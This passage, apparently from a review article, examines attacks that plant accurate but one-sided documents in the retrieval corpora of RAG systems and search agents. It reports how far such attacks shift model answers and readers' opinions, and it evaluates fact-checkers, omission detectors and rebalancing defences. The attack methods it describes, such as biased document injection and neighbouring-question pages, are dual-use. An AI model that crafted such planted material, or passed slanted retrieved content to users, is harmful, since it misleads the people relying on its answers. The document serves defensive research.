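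Planted documents made up a different share of what the model received. In the largest attack, an average of 1.74 of the five documents (35%) were planted when they supported the proposition, and 1.42 (28%) when they opposed it. The answers shifted even though more than three of the five documents were genuine on average. Wu and Saxena's attack, by contrast, left almost no genuine pages in the top five. Percentages from the two experiments therefore can't be compared without checking what each one measures.

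The prompt may have strengthened the effect, because it required the model to answer only from the retrieved documents, in three to five sentences, without saying that they were insufficient. A commercial assistant that draws on its own knowledge, or says that its sources look one-sided, might shift less. Yang and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to watch for imbalance and weigh both sides. In the largest attacks, this instruction alone reduced the score from +0.373 to +0.256 in one direction, but only moved it from −0.325 to −0.291 in the other. Wu and Saxena's results don't allow this comparison with and without an instruction, though the instruction they used was worded differently.

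#### What an average near zero can hide

Yang and colleagues warn that a score near 0 does not show that the answers are balanced. The average is 0 if all 210 answers present both sides, but it is also 0 if 105 answers strongly support their propositions and 105 strongly oppose them. In the second case, a reader who asks one question gets a one-sided answer. The share of neutral answers would distinguish the two cases.

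The wording of the questions creates a similar problem. Suppose someone who favours the congestion charge manipulates the answers to "Should the city keep the charge?" and "Should the city abolish the charge?" Success means "yes" to the first (+1) and "no" to the second (−1), so the average is 0. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, all the planted documents in one corpus push towards the same label, so their effects add up. A real campaign with one political aim could want "yes" on some questions and "no" on others. An auditor who averaged the raw answers would miss it. To detect it, the auditor would need to score each answer by whether it helps a particular interest.

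#### Replication and checks on the data

Yang and colleagues repeated the largest attacks with four models from other companies, keeping the questions and retrieved documents the same.

| Model | Supporting documents planted | Opposing documents planted | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 | 0.794 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | −0.095 | 0.413 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 | 0.788 |
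| Llama-4-Maverick-17B | +0.495 | −0.314 | 0.809 |

All eight scores have the sign that the attacker wanted. The gap in the last column largely cancels out a model's general tendency to agree or disagree, because that tendency affects both scores. The gap is 0.698 for Claude Opus 4.8 and much smaller for Gemma, and the confidence interval for Gemma's score with opposing documents reaches 0. Gemma also had the most blocked or refused answers, up to 18 of 210 in one condition, and the average excludes them. It is hard to tell whether Gemma resists the attack better or leans more towards support, because the comparison doesn't include a run of Gemma on the unmanipulated corpus.

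The evidence that the planted documents were true is stronger here than in most of this literature. The 252 documents that passed the human check included three for each topic and direction, and all of them leaned clearly in the intended direction. If six of the 588 documents had failed on either count, a random sample of 252 would have missed all six only about 3% of the time. "True" here means that the documents matched the ProCon passages supplied as sources. The checkers did not establish that those passages were correct.

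The check on the answer labels is weaker. GPT-5 mini's labels matched human-reviewed labels on 45 of 50 answers, but all 50 came from a corpus without planted documents. The check would therefore have missed any mistake that GPT-5 mini makes only on one-sided answers.

### When a true passage answers a different question

*Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how true answers to slightly different questions affect search agents, in which a language model runs several searches and opens pages before it answers. (Yulin Zhang is not the Zhang cited for the study of social biases.) In the paper's example, an agent asked to name the official winner of the Oscar for Best Picture finds a true statement about the film first announced as the winner, and names that film instead.

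The researchers started from questions with a known correct answer. For each, GPT-5.4 wrote a neighbouring question with a different answer, then confirmed in a separate step that this answer was right for the new question and wrong for the original. The researchers then added documents containing the neighbouring question, its correct answer and some background to the material the agent could search. An agent that read carefully would still answer the original question correctly.

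Each question has one right answer, so this design avoids having to choose a neutral baseline. Zhang and colleagues measured how far accuracy falls and how often the agent gives the neighbouring answer, which they call adoption. They ran each agent on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, three times per question with the added documents and three times without. Each cell below gives accuracy before and after adding the documents, with the adoption rate in brackets, all in per cent.

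| Benchmark | Tongyi DeepResearch | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBench | 69.3 → 52.0 (27.0) | 65.0 → 52.7 (23.0) | 74.3 → 71.0 (7.7) |
| GAIA | 66.0 → 57.3 (17.7) | 59.0 → 53.3 (22.0) | 62.3 → 57.0 (10.7) |
| BrowseComp+ | 27.0 → 19.3 (36.3) | 31.7 → 22.0 (29.0) | 43.0 → 52.3 (5.0) |
| HLE | 28.7 → 26.7 (17.7) | 30.7 → 24.3 (15.0) | 46.7 → 44.7 (13.7) |

Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average over the 12 combinations, but the drop varied widely by model. It was about 9 points for Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5 mini, and 0.3 for Gemini 3 Flash. Ordinary accuracy doesn't explain the difference. On XBench, Tongyi and Gemini had ordinary accuracy only five points apart, yet Tongyi lost 17.3 points and Gemini lost 3.3.

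Some of Gemini's resistance may come from its choice of which pages to open rather than from careful reading. In the agents' records for the 100 XBench questions, extracts from the added documents appeared in both agents' search results every time, but Tongyi opened at least one of those documents in 74 runs and Gemini in two.

Adoption rates count only runs with the added documents, so they may include answers that the agent would have given anyway. The clearest measure of the documents' effect is the rate on questions that the agent had answered correctly without them. On XBench, Tongyi switched to the neighbouring answer on 20.7% of those questions. The rate was 41.3% on questions it had got wrong without the documents, which fits Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that agents are most susceptible when they are uncertain.

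The added documents also changed answers in ways that adoption does not measure. In one case, Tongyi was looking for the identification number of a chemical compound and found 325.8, a molecular weight. It identified this as the wrong kind of number, but then searched for a compound with that weight and returned that compound's identification number, which was also wrong. The documents sometimes helped. Gemini's accuracy on BrowseComp+ rose by 9.3 points, and in at least one case it used the neighbouring answer as a clue to reach its own.

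Smaller tests with Tongyi varied the documents one feature at a time. Adoption was 9% when the agent saw the document early in its search, 10% in the middle and 15% late. It was 23% when the document gave the answer as a labelled field and 19% when it used ordinary prose. Each condition had only about 100 questions, so these differences come from a handful of answers and the order is suggestive at best. Zhang and colleagues found a larger difference when they compared ten records of one neighbouring question with ten records spread over several. Accuracy was 49.5% with the repeated question and 73.0% with the varied ones, while adoption differed less, at 20.2% and 15.0%. Repeating a single answer seems to reduce accuracy more than the same number of mixed records.

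Zhang and colleagues also tried a defence that instructed GPT-5 mini to keep track of the question's exact conditions and to state what each piece of evidence supports before using it. Over three runs of the 100 XBench questions, adoption fell from 20.7% to 14.3% (confidence interval for the reduction, 0.7 to 12.0 points). Accuracy without the added documents barely changed, at 64.0% and 64.3%.

The instruction had a much smaller effect on accuracy under attack, which rose from 52.0% to 53.7%. Wrong answers other than the planted one rose from 27.3% to 32.0%, so when the model avoided the planted answer, it often still answered incorrectly. An evaluation that counted only planted answers would make this defence look better than it is.

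Zhang and colleagues kept their documents off the web because publishing them would contaminate the benchmarks for everyone else. For the three benchmarks that need web search, they mixed the documents into real Google results and ranked the combined list by similarity to the query. The experiment therefore measures what agents do with such a page after a search finds it, not how easily a stranger could get the page into search results, which would also depend on indexing and the site's reputation. A company could try to win sales by publishing an accurate page about a product that closely matches a popular request but fails one of its conditions, and an agent might recommend the product anyway.

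### Misleading text from ordinary users

Language models wrote the planted documents in these experiments. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, instead used posts that people had written for their own reasons. Their dataset, RAGuard, contains 2,648 political claims rated by the fact-checking website PolitiFact and 16,331 associated documents from Reddit. A system has to decide whether each claim is true or false.

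The documents are labelled supporting (16.4%), misleading (11.1%) or irrelevant (72.5%). Zeng and colleagues define a misleading document as one that distorts facts through selective framing, omission or biased presentation, and may contain partial truths. Every system they tested did worse with misleading documents than with no documents.

RAGuard does not isolate passages that are true but misleading, because it labels documents by their effect on a language model's verdict in a simulated fact-checking exam, not by their accuracy. A post that states a falsehood and a post that leaves out an important fact can both be labelled "misleading", and Zeng and colleagues describe the material as naturally occurring misinformation. The labelling also makes it likely that models tested on these documents will lose some accuracy, because it selects documents that have already led a model to the wrong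 verdict. Studying omission on its own would require checking the 1,812 misleading documents and separating out the true ones.

### Effects on readers

A slanted answer matters most if it changes what the reader thinks. Gong et al. and Chen et al. each compared people who received answers from a manipulated RAG system with people who received answers from an unmanipulated one.

Gong and colleagues recruited 54 college students, split them into two groups of 27 and did not tell them the study's purpose. Each student questioned the system in three rounds on each of two topics, then rated their own position on a seven-point scale. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of scale on three other topics. The table gives both sets of averages on a scale from 1 (strong opposition) to 7 (strong support).

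| Topic | Study | Direction of manipulation | Unmanipulated group | Manipulated group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming vegetarian | Gong and colleagues | In favour | 3.70 | 4.66 |
| Colonising space | Gong and colleagues | Against | 5.56 | 4.54 |
| Genetically modified organisms | Chen and colleagues | In favour | 4.88 | 5.55 |
| Corporate income tax | Chen and colleagues | Against | 3.59 | 2.70 |
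| Medical aid in dying | Chen and colleagues | Against | 4.70 | 2.66 |

All five differences were in the intended direction, and four were close to one point. The fifth, on medical aid in dying, was about two points, enough that one group leaned towards support and the other against. On space colonisation, the manipulated group still leaned slightly in favour.

Chen and colleagues report that all three of their differences are statistically significant at the 5% level. The differences are about 0.6 to 1.2 times the typical spread of opinion within a group, which is large for a brief encounter with a question-answering system. If opinions in Gong and colleagues' groups were spread about as widely, their differences would be roughly two to three times what chance alone typically produces. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but with 27 people per group the possibility is not negligible.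 The figures compare different people, so some of each difference could also reflect what the groups already believed.

Both teams edited documents to make them rank higher, so neither study purely tests the effect of true but one-sided passages. Gong and colleagues used a language model to edit the argument itself, changing wording and adding material while keeping the chosen stance. Chen and colleagues placed a short machine-generated text in front of documents that already expressed the opinion they wanted to promote. Their experiment is closer to selective retrieval, since the arguments came from existing documents and the added text was mainly there to get those documents into the top three.

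Chen and colleagues also checked how often answers change without manipulation. They asked a system with an unaltered corpus the same questions twice, and the stance of its answers changed in 6.7% to 10.0% of cases, depending on the language model. With the same retriever and altered documents, they changed the stance in 37% to 53% of cases. Random variation therefore explains only a small part of the difference between answers from the unaltered and altered systems.

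## Tests of fact-checkers and omission detectors

An automated fact-checker usually splits a text into separate claims, searches for evidence on each one, and returns a verdict, typically "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Given the resident's five passages, it would extract the claim that car traffic in the centre fell by 15%, find the traffic counts and mark the claim as supported. It would do the same for the claims about the buses, the air, the injuries and the tram line, so all five passages would pass.

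Any other selection from the ten findings would also pass, because all ten are true and a text passes whenever each of its claims passes. This includes all 252 possible sets of five, whether they contain only favourable findings or a mixture. Under this rule, deleting a claim can never turn a pass into a fail, so a more accurate checker has the same weakness.

Splitting a text into claims can also remove the part that misleads. Suppose the press office writes, "The charge began in January, and car traffic fell by 15%." Most readers will infer that the charge caused the fall. This is an implicature, something a reader infers beyond the literal words. A checker splits the sentence into two claims, both true, and never tests the implicature. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, acknowledges this as a limit of those methods.

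Formal methods do better with arithmetic. VeriFin tests financial claims against filed data. According to *SoK*, it accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems compared with it accepted between 6 and 92. A checker like that could confirm that collection costs take up a third of the charge's revenue, but only if someone gave it that claim to check.

### Why a faithful answer can still be one-sided

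Many developers of RAG systems also measure faithfulness, which compares the answer with the retrieved passages instead of with outside evidence. A simple version is

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{claims in the answer that the passages support}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

An answer that repeats the five favourable findings scores 5/5, or 1. If the language model adds, from its training data, that small shops in the centre lost sales, the score falls to 5/6, or 0.83, because none of the five passages supports that sentence. The measure is useful for catching fabricated claims, but here it penalises the only sentence from which the resident would have learned of an unfavourable effect.

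Some evaluations also test completeness, meaning whether the answer includes everything important in the passages. This would catch a model that ignored an unfavourable passage it received. But if all five passages are favourable, a faithful and complete answer can still present only one side.

### What WikiCheck made of the planted passages

To test per-claim checking, Wu and Saxena split their planted passages and the ordinary Wikipedia pages into sentences and sent each one to WikiCheck, an automated fact-checking service.

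| Passages | Sentences that WikiCheck could not decide | Share supported among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71% | 63% |
| Planted, positive direction | 69% | 73% |
| Planted, negative direction | 68% | 79% |

Multiplying these averages gives rough counts per 100 sentences. In ordinary pages, WikiCheck supported about 18 sentences and refuted 11. In planted passages, it supported 23 to 25 and refuted 7 or 8. An operator who deleted every passage with a refuted sentence would therefore delete ordinary passages more often than planted ones. With 20 sentences per passage and independent verdicts, this rule would remove about 90% of ordinary passages and 80% of planted ones.

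WikiCheck's errors probably explain much of the gap. It refuted 37% of the sentences it could decide in ordinary Wikipedia pages, and it is unlikely that so many are false. Wu and Saxena say it wrongly refutes some sentences because they are true only in the context of their passage, and others because it fails to recognise that they are true. Many of the sentences it could not decide were definitions or descriptions with nothing to check, or concerned facts missing from its knowledge base.

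Each planted passage addresses one question directly, so its sentences may be easier to check in isolation. The higher support rate is therefore weak evidence that the planted passages are more accurate than Wikipedia. It also isn't strong evidence that they are true, because WikiCheck returned no verdict on more than two thirds of their sentences. The human check of Yang and colleagues' planted documents is better evidence on that point.

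The test shows that this checker could not have filtered out the planted passages. A flawless checker would do no better if the planted passages and the others were all true, because it would find support for every sentence it could judge. An operator could instead distrust passages with unusually high support, but that would penalise anyone who writes clearly and cites good sources.

### The case for checking anyway

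In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) argues that automated fact-checking is the best defence for AI agents that search for information and act on it. Most existing defences look for hidden instructions in retrieved documents, such as a command to transfer money, but an attacker can supply false, biased or incomplete information instead. Neither people nor programs can reliably recognise deception from the wording alone, so an agent has to look for evidence outside the document.

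Schlichtkrull proposes five steps. The agent chooses which claims are worth checking, retrieves independent evidence, investigates the source, decides whether to believe the claim, and explains the decision to the user. Human fact-checkers and historians routinely investigate sources, but this step is not standard in automated fact-checking.

To estimate how much this could help, Schlichtkrull gave 19 language models 60 invented scenarios in areas such as finance, healthcare and charity. In each, an agent had found a manipulative document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for its user. In some runs the model also received a sentence refuting the document, a critical note about its source, or both. The table gives the share of attacks that the models passed on to the user.

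| What the model received | Average of 19 models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The document alone | 88% | 62% | 98% |
| A refutation as well | 39% | 3% | 77% |
| A warning about the source as well | 15% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 5% | 0% | 32% |

These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Schlichtkrull gave the agents the refutations and warnings, so they didn't have to find them. Schlichtkrull also reports that the best fact-checking systems verify only 60–65% of real-world claims correctly. All 60 documents were attacks, so a model that rejected everything would have scored a perfect 0%. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

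When every passage is true, an honest refutation is impossible because the facts, such as the 15% fall in traffic, are real. A warning about the source is still possible, such as "The city's press office published all five of these pages." In the experiment, warnings alone worked better than refutations alone, which is encouraging for this part of the defence. But many of the scenarios involved frauds such as fake charities, and a warning about a press office is much milder. If someone has instead removed the unfavourable passages, there may be no source to warn about.

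Searching for independent evidence can also help if the system passes what it finds to the language model along with the verdict. An agent that looks up the fall in traffic may find an article about the bridge closure. The claim is still true, so a system that keeps only the verdict discards its most useful finding. The search also needs a different index from the one that produced the passages, because whoever manipulated the original results may have manipulated the evidence too. Schlichtkrull notes that attackers can plant material in the sources that fact-checkers use.

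### Asking a model whether a claim is misleading

A developer could ask a language model how misleading a text is, rather than whether it is true. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to rate claims that PolitiFact had already checked. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged 92% of the 1,958 claims that PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false, but also 48% of the 201 it had rated true or mostly true. Some of those true claims may be misleading, but a filter with this threshold would discard nearly half of the accurate material.

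Models seem to have particular trouble with messages that mislead by leaving something out. *RCMN* (2026) tested models on public messages that combine text and images, giving them only the claim and some context. The models could often infer how readers would interpret a message and what its author intended, but they were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, especially when it did so by omitting information.

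Detection improves when the model receives an explanation of what is missing. Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Beware of deception*, trained a classifier to sort PolitiFact claims into true, half-true and false. One of their examples of a half-truth is a report that electronic gadgets will be mandatory for a census, which omits that the government will provide them. The classifier read each claim along with one or two sentences from the fact-checker's explanation, and reached an F1 score of 0.82. (F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

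The error table in that study appears to have its axes swapped, because the rows labelled as model outputs add up to the actual numbers of true, false and half-true claims in the test set. If the axes are switched back, the classifier recognised 408 of 481 half-truths (85%) and wrongly called 96 of 460 true claims half-true (21%). These rates depend on a human fact-checker having already found and explained the omission, and a resident who had that explanation wouldn't need the classifier.

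More recent benchmarks confirm that the problem persists but don't give operators a detector they can rely on. Tang, Wang and Tung, in *The Missing Parts*, assembled 15,000 political claims and report that existing models struggle with claims that are correct but omit critical context. Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues (2026), in *TruthTrap*, gave nine models questions about Iran in English and Farsi, each with a true but misleading hint, and found what they call a significant limitation in the answers. They measured whether the hints misled the models, not whether the models could recognise them as misleading. They recommend robust fact-verification, but checking a true hint would only confirm that it is true.

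### Comparing a report with other reports

A missing fact is easier to find if another text contains it. Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2024), in *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting*, compared different outlets' coverage of the same event. They pool the statements from all the articles about an event *e* and use a language model to pick out the important ones, *Iₑ*. The important statements missing from an article *dᵢ* are then

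$$c_i=I_e\setminus d_i$$

where the backslash means "without those in". If two newspapers report that the bridge closed in the year the congestion charge began and a third doesn't, the closure appears on the third newspaper's list.

Ten people rated the importance of statements about 82 controversial events after reading a neutral article about each, and their ratings were used to train the model. Without an article for context, a small model judged importance correctly 62% of the time, no better than the 64% it would have scored by calling every statement very important. With 100 words from a neutral article, its accuracy rose to 85%, and the best model reached 90% with 500 words. A summary of one left-leaning and one right-leaning article worked about as well as a neutral article, which is useful where no neutral account exists.

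Judging importance is only part of detecting cherry-picking. Jaradat and colleagues ran the full method on 2,453 events and calculated the average number of important statements each outlet left out. They compared these averages with two websites' ratings of the outlets' political bias. The rank correlations were 0.28 and 0.32, and neither was significant at the 5% level. The ratings cover other kinds of bias too, so a weak correlation doesn't prove the method fails. But nobody labelled which omissions were slanted and which were ordinary editing, so the method's detection and false alarm rates for cherry-picking are unknown.

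*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) uses omissions to help classify news as real or fake. Its system, OmiGraph, collects similar articles from the preceding days and splits them and the target article into segments. A language model then compares pairs of segments and describes what the target left out and why, for example "to downplay the political motivations behind actions". A neural network combines these descriptions with the output of an ordinary detector. Adding OmiGraph to several detectors raised F1 by an average of 5.4% and accuracy by 5.3%. For one standard English detector, F1 rose from 0.711 to 0.753.

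These gains don't measure how well OmiGraph detects true but misleading stories, because its "fake" category includes fabricated ones. Real news also omits things. Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the omissions into types and found that real news more often simplified complex issues, while misinformation more often left out comparative figures and dissenting views. A one-sided account of the congestion charge would omit both the traffic figures for the ring road and the shopkeepers' complaints.

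In another version, a language model generated the missing context without searching for other articles. F1 was 0.734 or 0.742, depending on the instructions, so this version kept between half and three quarters of the improvement. A model's general knowledge may therefore partly substitute for other reports. Some of the gain may also come from the model's overall assessment of the article, which the experiment does not separate from its knowledge of missing facts.

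A method in *Latent Causal Void* (2026) also compares each sentence of an article with other reports from the same period, but it states the specific fact that the sentence leaves out. A missing fact such as "the main bridge was closed that year" is much more useful to an investigator than a score, because the investigator can check whether it is true and whether it matters.

### Comparing a text with its source

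In some cases a fuller version of the same text exists. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, studied article previews, the headline and image that social media users see before opening an article. In one example, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the article highlights public concern about its effect on ordinary immigrants. The researchers built a test set of 1,000 previews, half of them misleading, and gave each model the full article for comparison.

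| Model | Misleading previews flagged | Other previews flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 71% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 76% | 19% |
| OMGuard | 88% | 16% |

The "Thinking" models reason at length before they answer. This reasoning raised the small model's detection rate by 29 points, but it also raised the false alarm rate by 27. In the large model, it raised only the false alarm rate. OMGuard is the small model after further training. It writes down what a reader would conclude from the preview alone and from the full article, then judges whether the two conclusions differ substantially.

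OMGuard and the large model without extended reasoning are both 86% accurate on this balanced test set. But if only one preview in ten were misleading, 68% of the large model's flags would be correct, compared with 38% of OMGuard's. Real previews may also be harder to classify, because Li and colleagues kept only examples on which two other language models had agreed.

RAG systems could use the same comparison, since many retrieve paragraphs from longer documents. Suppose the paragraph about the 15% fall in traffic comes from an audit report that discusses the bridge closure two pages later. Comparing the paragraph with the whole report would reveal the omission, but this wouldn't work if someone had planted a short page that never mentioned the bridge.

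#### Judges that check clinical notes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured omission detection more carefully than the other studies. Some doctors use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. A second language model, called a judge, often checks the note against the transcript. Fox and colleagues prepared 112 notes that included the important facts from the transcript. From these they made 293 notes with one fact removed and 202 with one fact added or altered.

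The study tested eight versions of the judge, which differed in whether they checked only faithfulness or also completeness, whether they answered yes or no or gave a score, and whether they ran once or eight times. One test measured how often the judge gave a flawed note a worse score than the correct version, where guessing would give 0.5. The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The simplest faithfulness judge scored exactly 0.500 on omissions, even though the missing fact was in the transcript it was given.

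In practice a judge sees one note and has no correct twin to compare it with. The table gives the results for that situation.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, yes or no, one run | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, yes or no, one run | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, score, eight runs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, then check each one separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
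| One prompt that does both steps | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Asking the judge to look for omissions made it flag more notes of both kinds. Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether the note recorded each one. A question such as "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?" gives the model something specific to look for, unlike "Is anything missing?" An automatic search for better prompts independently produced the same procedure.

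Even the best method missed 63% of the notes with omissions. The rules for flagging a note, both for this method and for the one that checks each fact separately, were set after the results were in, which may make both methods look better than they are. On a smaller set of notes held back from the prompt search, checking each fact separately found 20.6% of omissions with 2.1% false alarms. Fox and colleagues run such a judge in their own product, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

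The weakness with omissions appears in more than one model. The main experiments used a GPT model with its reasoning switched off. When Fox and colleagues repeated two of the eight designs with a Gemini model, it scored at least 0.95 on added or altered facts and at most 0.68 on omissions, although one design detected about 20% of omissions with under 4% false alarms. They also describe AbsenceBench, a 2025 test outside medicine in which models compared an original document with an edited one. The models found most insertions, but their scores were on average 56.9% lower for deletions. Human reviewers may not share this weakness. In a separate study of draft messages to patients, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

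### Where the reference comes from

An omission detector needs something to compare the text with. The five favourable passages are the same whether someone has hidden five others or no others exist, so a detector given only those passages must flag both cases equally often, however good its model is.

This result does not apply to the studies above because their detectors have some kind of reference. Each kind of reference has an approximate equivalent for the congestion charge.

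| Reference | Equivalent for the congestion charge | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Other reports of the same event | Coverage in several local newspapers | All of them rewrote the same press release |
| The full article | The document that a passage came from | The document is itself one-sided |
| The transcript | A complete record of the evidence on the charge | Nobody has such a record |
| A language model's general knowledge | Effects that studies found in other cities | The missing fact is local, like the bridge closure |

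A reference can also be wrong. Fox and colleagues had planned to use notes written by clinicians as their standard, but all 98 they examined differed materially from the transcript, with an average of 7 to 11 discrepancies per note. Deciding which omissions matter was also difficult. Two models that graded the importance of the same facts agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With written criteria, agreement was 0.66, but that comparison used different models and facts. People would probably also disagree about the criteria for a contested policy, since a shopkeeper and a cyclist have different views of what an account of the charge must include.

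A RAG system produces one reference that an omission detector could use, the candidate pool. If the five unfavourable findings rank sixth to tenth, a program could list the facts in the whole pool and check which of them the answer leaves out. It would then report the lost sales in small shops and the traffic on the ring road as missing. This would take more compute, because a model would have to read 20 or 50 passages instead of five. It would also fail if someone had removed the unfavourable passages from the corpus, or had planted enough favourable ones to fill the pool.

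## Experiments that rebalance the passages without identifying the planted ones

An operator can change which five passages about the congestion charge reach the language model without knowing which ones someone planted. Wu and Saxena's filter, BiasDef, tries to remove the planted passages. A rebalancing method instead limits how many of the five can be similar to each other or take the same side, regardless of where they came from.

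The operator then doesn't need to prove intent or act on flags that may be wrong most of the time. Rebalancing also corrects skew that nobody intended. *Beyond Relevance* (2024) tested retrievers with neutral questions over a collection with a deliberately even mix of stances, and supporting documents still came up more often than opposing ones. Chen and Choi (2024) found the same tendency on two-sided questions in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*. When the top five results covered only one side, it was usually the supporting one.

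### Penalising similar passages

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a ranking method from 1998, builds the final set one passage at a time. If *R* is the candidate pool, *S* the set chosen so far and *q* the question, the next passage is

$$d^*=\underset{d\in R\setminus S}{\arg\max}\Big[\lambda\,\mathrm{Sim}(d,q)-(1-\lambda)\max_{d_j\in S}\mathrm{Sim}(d,d_j)\Big]$$

The first term raises a passage's score according to its similarity to the question. The second subtracts the passage's similarity to the chosen passage it most resembles. λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

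Suppose the system has already chosen "Car traffic in the centre fell by 15%", and two other findings each have a similarity of 0.8 to the question. "Traffic on the ring road rose" has a similarity of 0.9 to the chosen finding because they share much of their vocabulary, while "The revenue paid for a new tram line" has a similarity of only 0.6. With λ = 0.5, the ring road scores 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05 and the tram line scores 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.10. MMR therefore adds a second favourable finding and passes over the unfavourable one. These similarities are invented, but *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection in general terms, that opposing texts on one topic may use similar words, and MMR then penalises choosing both.

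SMART, which Li, Hu and Wan (2024), in *SMART-RAG*, introduced, adds a measure of conflict. It works on sentences, and a natural language inference model (a classifier that estimates whether one text contradicts another) gives each pair a conflict score *c* between 0 and 1. SMART combines this with the pair's cosine similarity *s*:

$$K_{ij}=s_{ij}\,e^{-\gamma(1-c_{ij})}$$

The setting γ controls how much conflict matters. For two sentences with relevance *rᵢ* and *rⱼ*, the probability of choosing both rises with

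$$r_i^2\,r_j^2\,(1-K_{ij}^2)$$

and a determinant extends the same idea to larger sets. Take two equally relevant sentences with a similarity of 0.8, and let γ be 0.8. The last factor is 0.87 if they don't conflict at all and 0.36 if they certainly do. SMART thus discourages the choice of contradictory sentences. Its purpose is to give a model coherent material for questions with one right answer, and a contested question often needs the very pairs that it separates.

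The conflict term may matter less when every passage is true, because two true findings can't contradict each other. For example, traffic can fall in the centre and rise on the ring road. Contradictions appear mainly where passages draw conclusions, such as "the charge has succeeded" and "the charge has failed". Even on factual questions, the term made little difference in SMART's tests, raising accuracy from 92.3% to 93.5% on a fact-verification test and lowering it from 49.9% to 49.3% on a trivia test.

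### MMR and SMART against planted passages

Wu and Saxena tested both methods against their attack, Epistemic Bias Injection. The retriever returned 20 passages, and MMR (λ = 0.5) or SMART chose five of them. The table covers the negative direction. Its last two rows show how far the polarization score of the DeepSeek model's answers moved. These shifts are converted from percentages because each method has a different average score without the attack.

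| | No defence | MMR | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant share of the top five, nothing planted | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Relevant share, 1 passage planted | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Relevant share, 10 planted | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Planted share, 1 planted | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Planted share, 10 planted | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Shift in answers, 1 planted | 0.040 | 0.048 | 0.044 |
| Shift in answers, 10 planted | 0.079 | 0.046 | 0.038 |

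Against ten planted passages, both methods reduce the attacker's share of the top five from nearly all five places to one or slightly more, and the answers move about half as far. But even without an attack, they also reduce the number of relevant pages in the top five from 3.2 to about 1.7. This loss affects every question, so if attackers target one question in a hundred, the other 99 get fewer relevant pages with no benefit.

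Neither method helped against a single planted passage. The passage reached the top five as often as before, and the answers moved slightly further than with no defence, probably because there were fewer relevant pages to counter it. The difference is small, though, and could be random variation in the answers.

The relevant share rises again as the attacker plants more passages. Wu and Saxena explain that the planted passages form a cluster in the embedding space, so the penalty for similarity favours other pages. Their attack makes such a cluster likely because it generates all ten passages as variations on one biased text. If an attacker instead wrote ten different arguments for the same conclusion, MMR would penalise them less. The five favourable findings about the charge concern traffic, buses, air, injuries and a tram line, so they are already varied by MMR's standard.

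A better choice of λ might recover some of the lost relevance. Chen and Choi tuned λ for each of eight combinations of retriever and corpus, with no attacker, and counted how often the top five passages covered every perspective on a question. MMR improved coverage in four of the eight combinations, with the largest gain from 30.6% to 33.6% of questions. The share of retrieved passages that contained any of the perspectives fell in all eight.

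### A fixed quota for each side

Yang and colleagues control stance directly. A classifier labels each of the 20 highest-ranked documents as supporting, opposing or neutral on the question. A fixed rule then selects the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one. If a category has too few documents, the rule draws on ranks 21 to 50. If there still aren't enough, it fills the remaining places with the highest-ranked documents left, whatever their stance.

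Given the ten findings about the charge, the resident's system would pass along two from each column. None of the ten is neutral, so the fifth would be the highest-ranked remaining finding.

The last part of the method is the instruction to watch for imbalance, weigh both sides, and give a balanced answer if the question is genuinely contested. It includes a warning to the language model that some documents may be longer or more forceful than others.

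The classifier has 355 million parameters and is small enough to run on the operator's own computer. Yang and colleagues started from a version trained for natural language inference, trained it further on 1,898 documents, each with a paraphrase, and always tested it on topics not used in training. It labelled 90.5% of the planted documents correctly. On the original documents, its F1 was 0.973 for neutral ones but only about 0.85 for supporting and opposing ones. Most of its mistakes were therefore of the most harmful kind, labelling a supporting document as opposing or the reverse.

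The table compares the two parts of the method, separately and together, in the four largest attacks. A score of 0 means that supporting and opposing answers cancel out.

| Planted documents | No defence | Instruction only | Quota only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting, 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| Supporting, 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Opposing, 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
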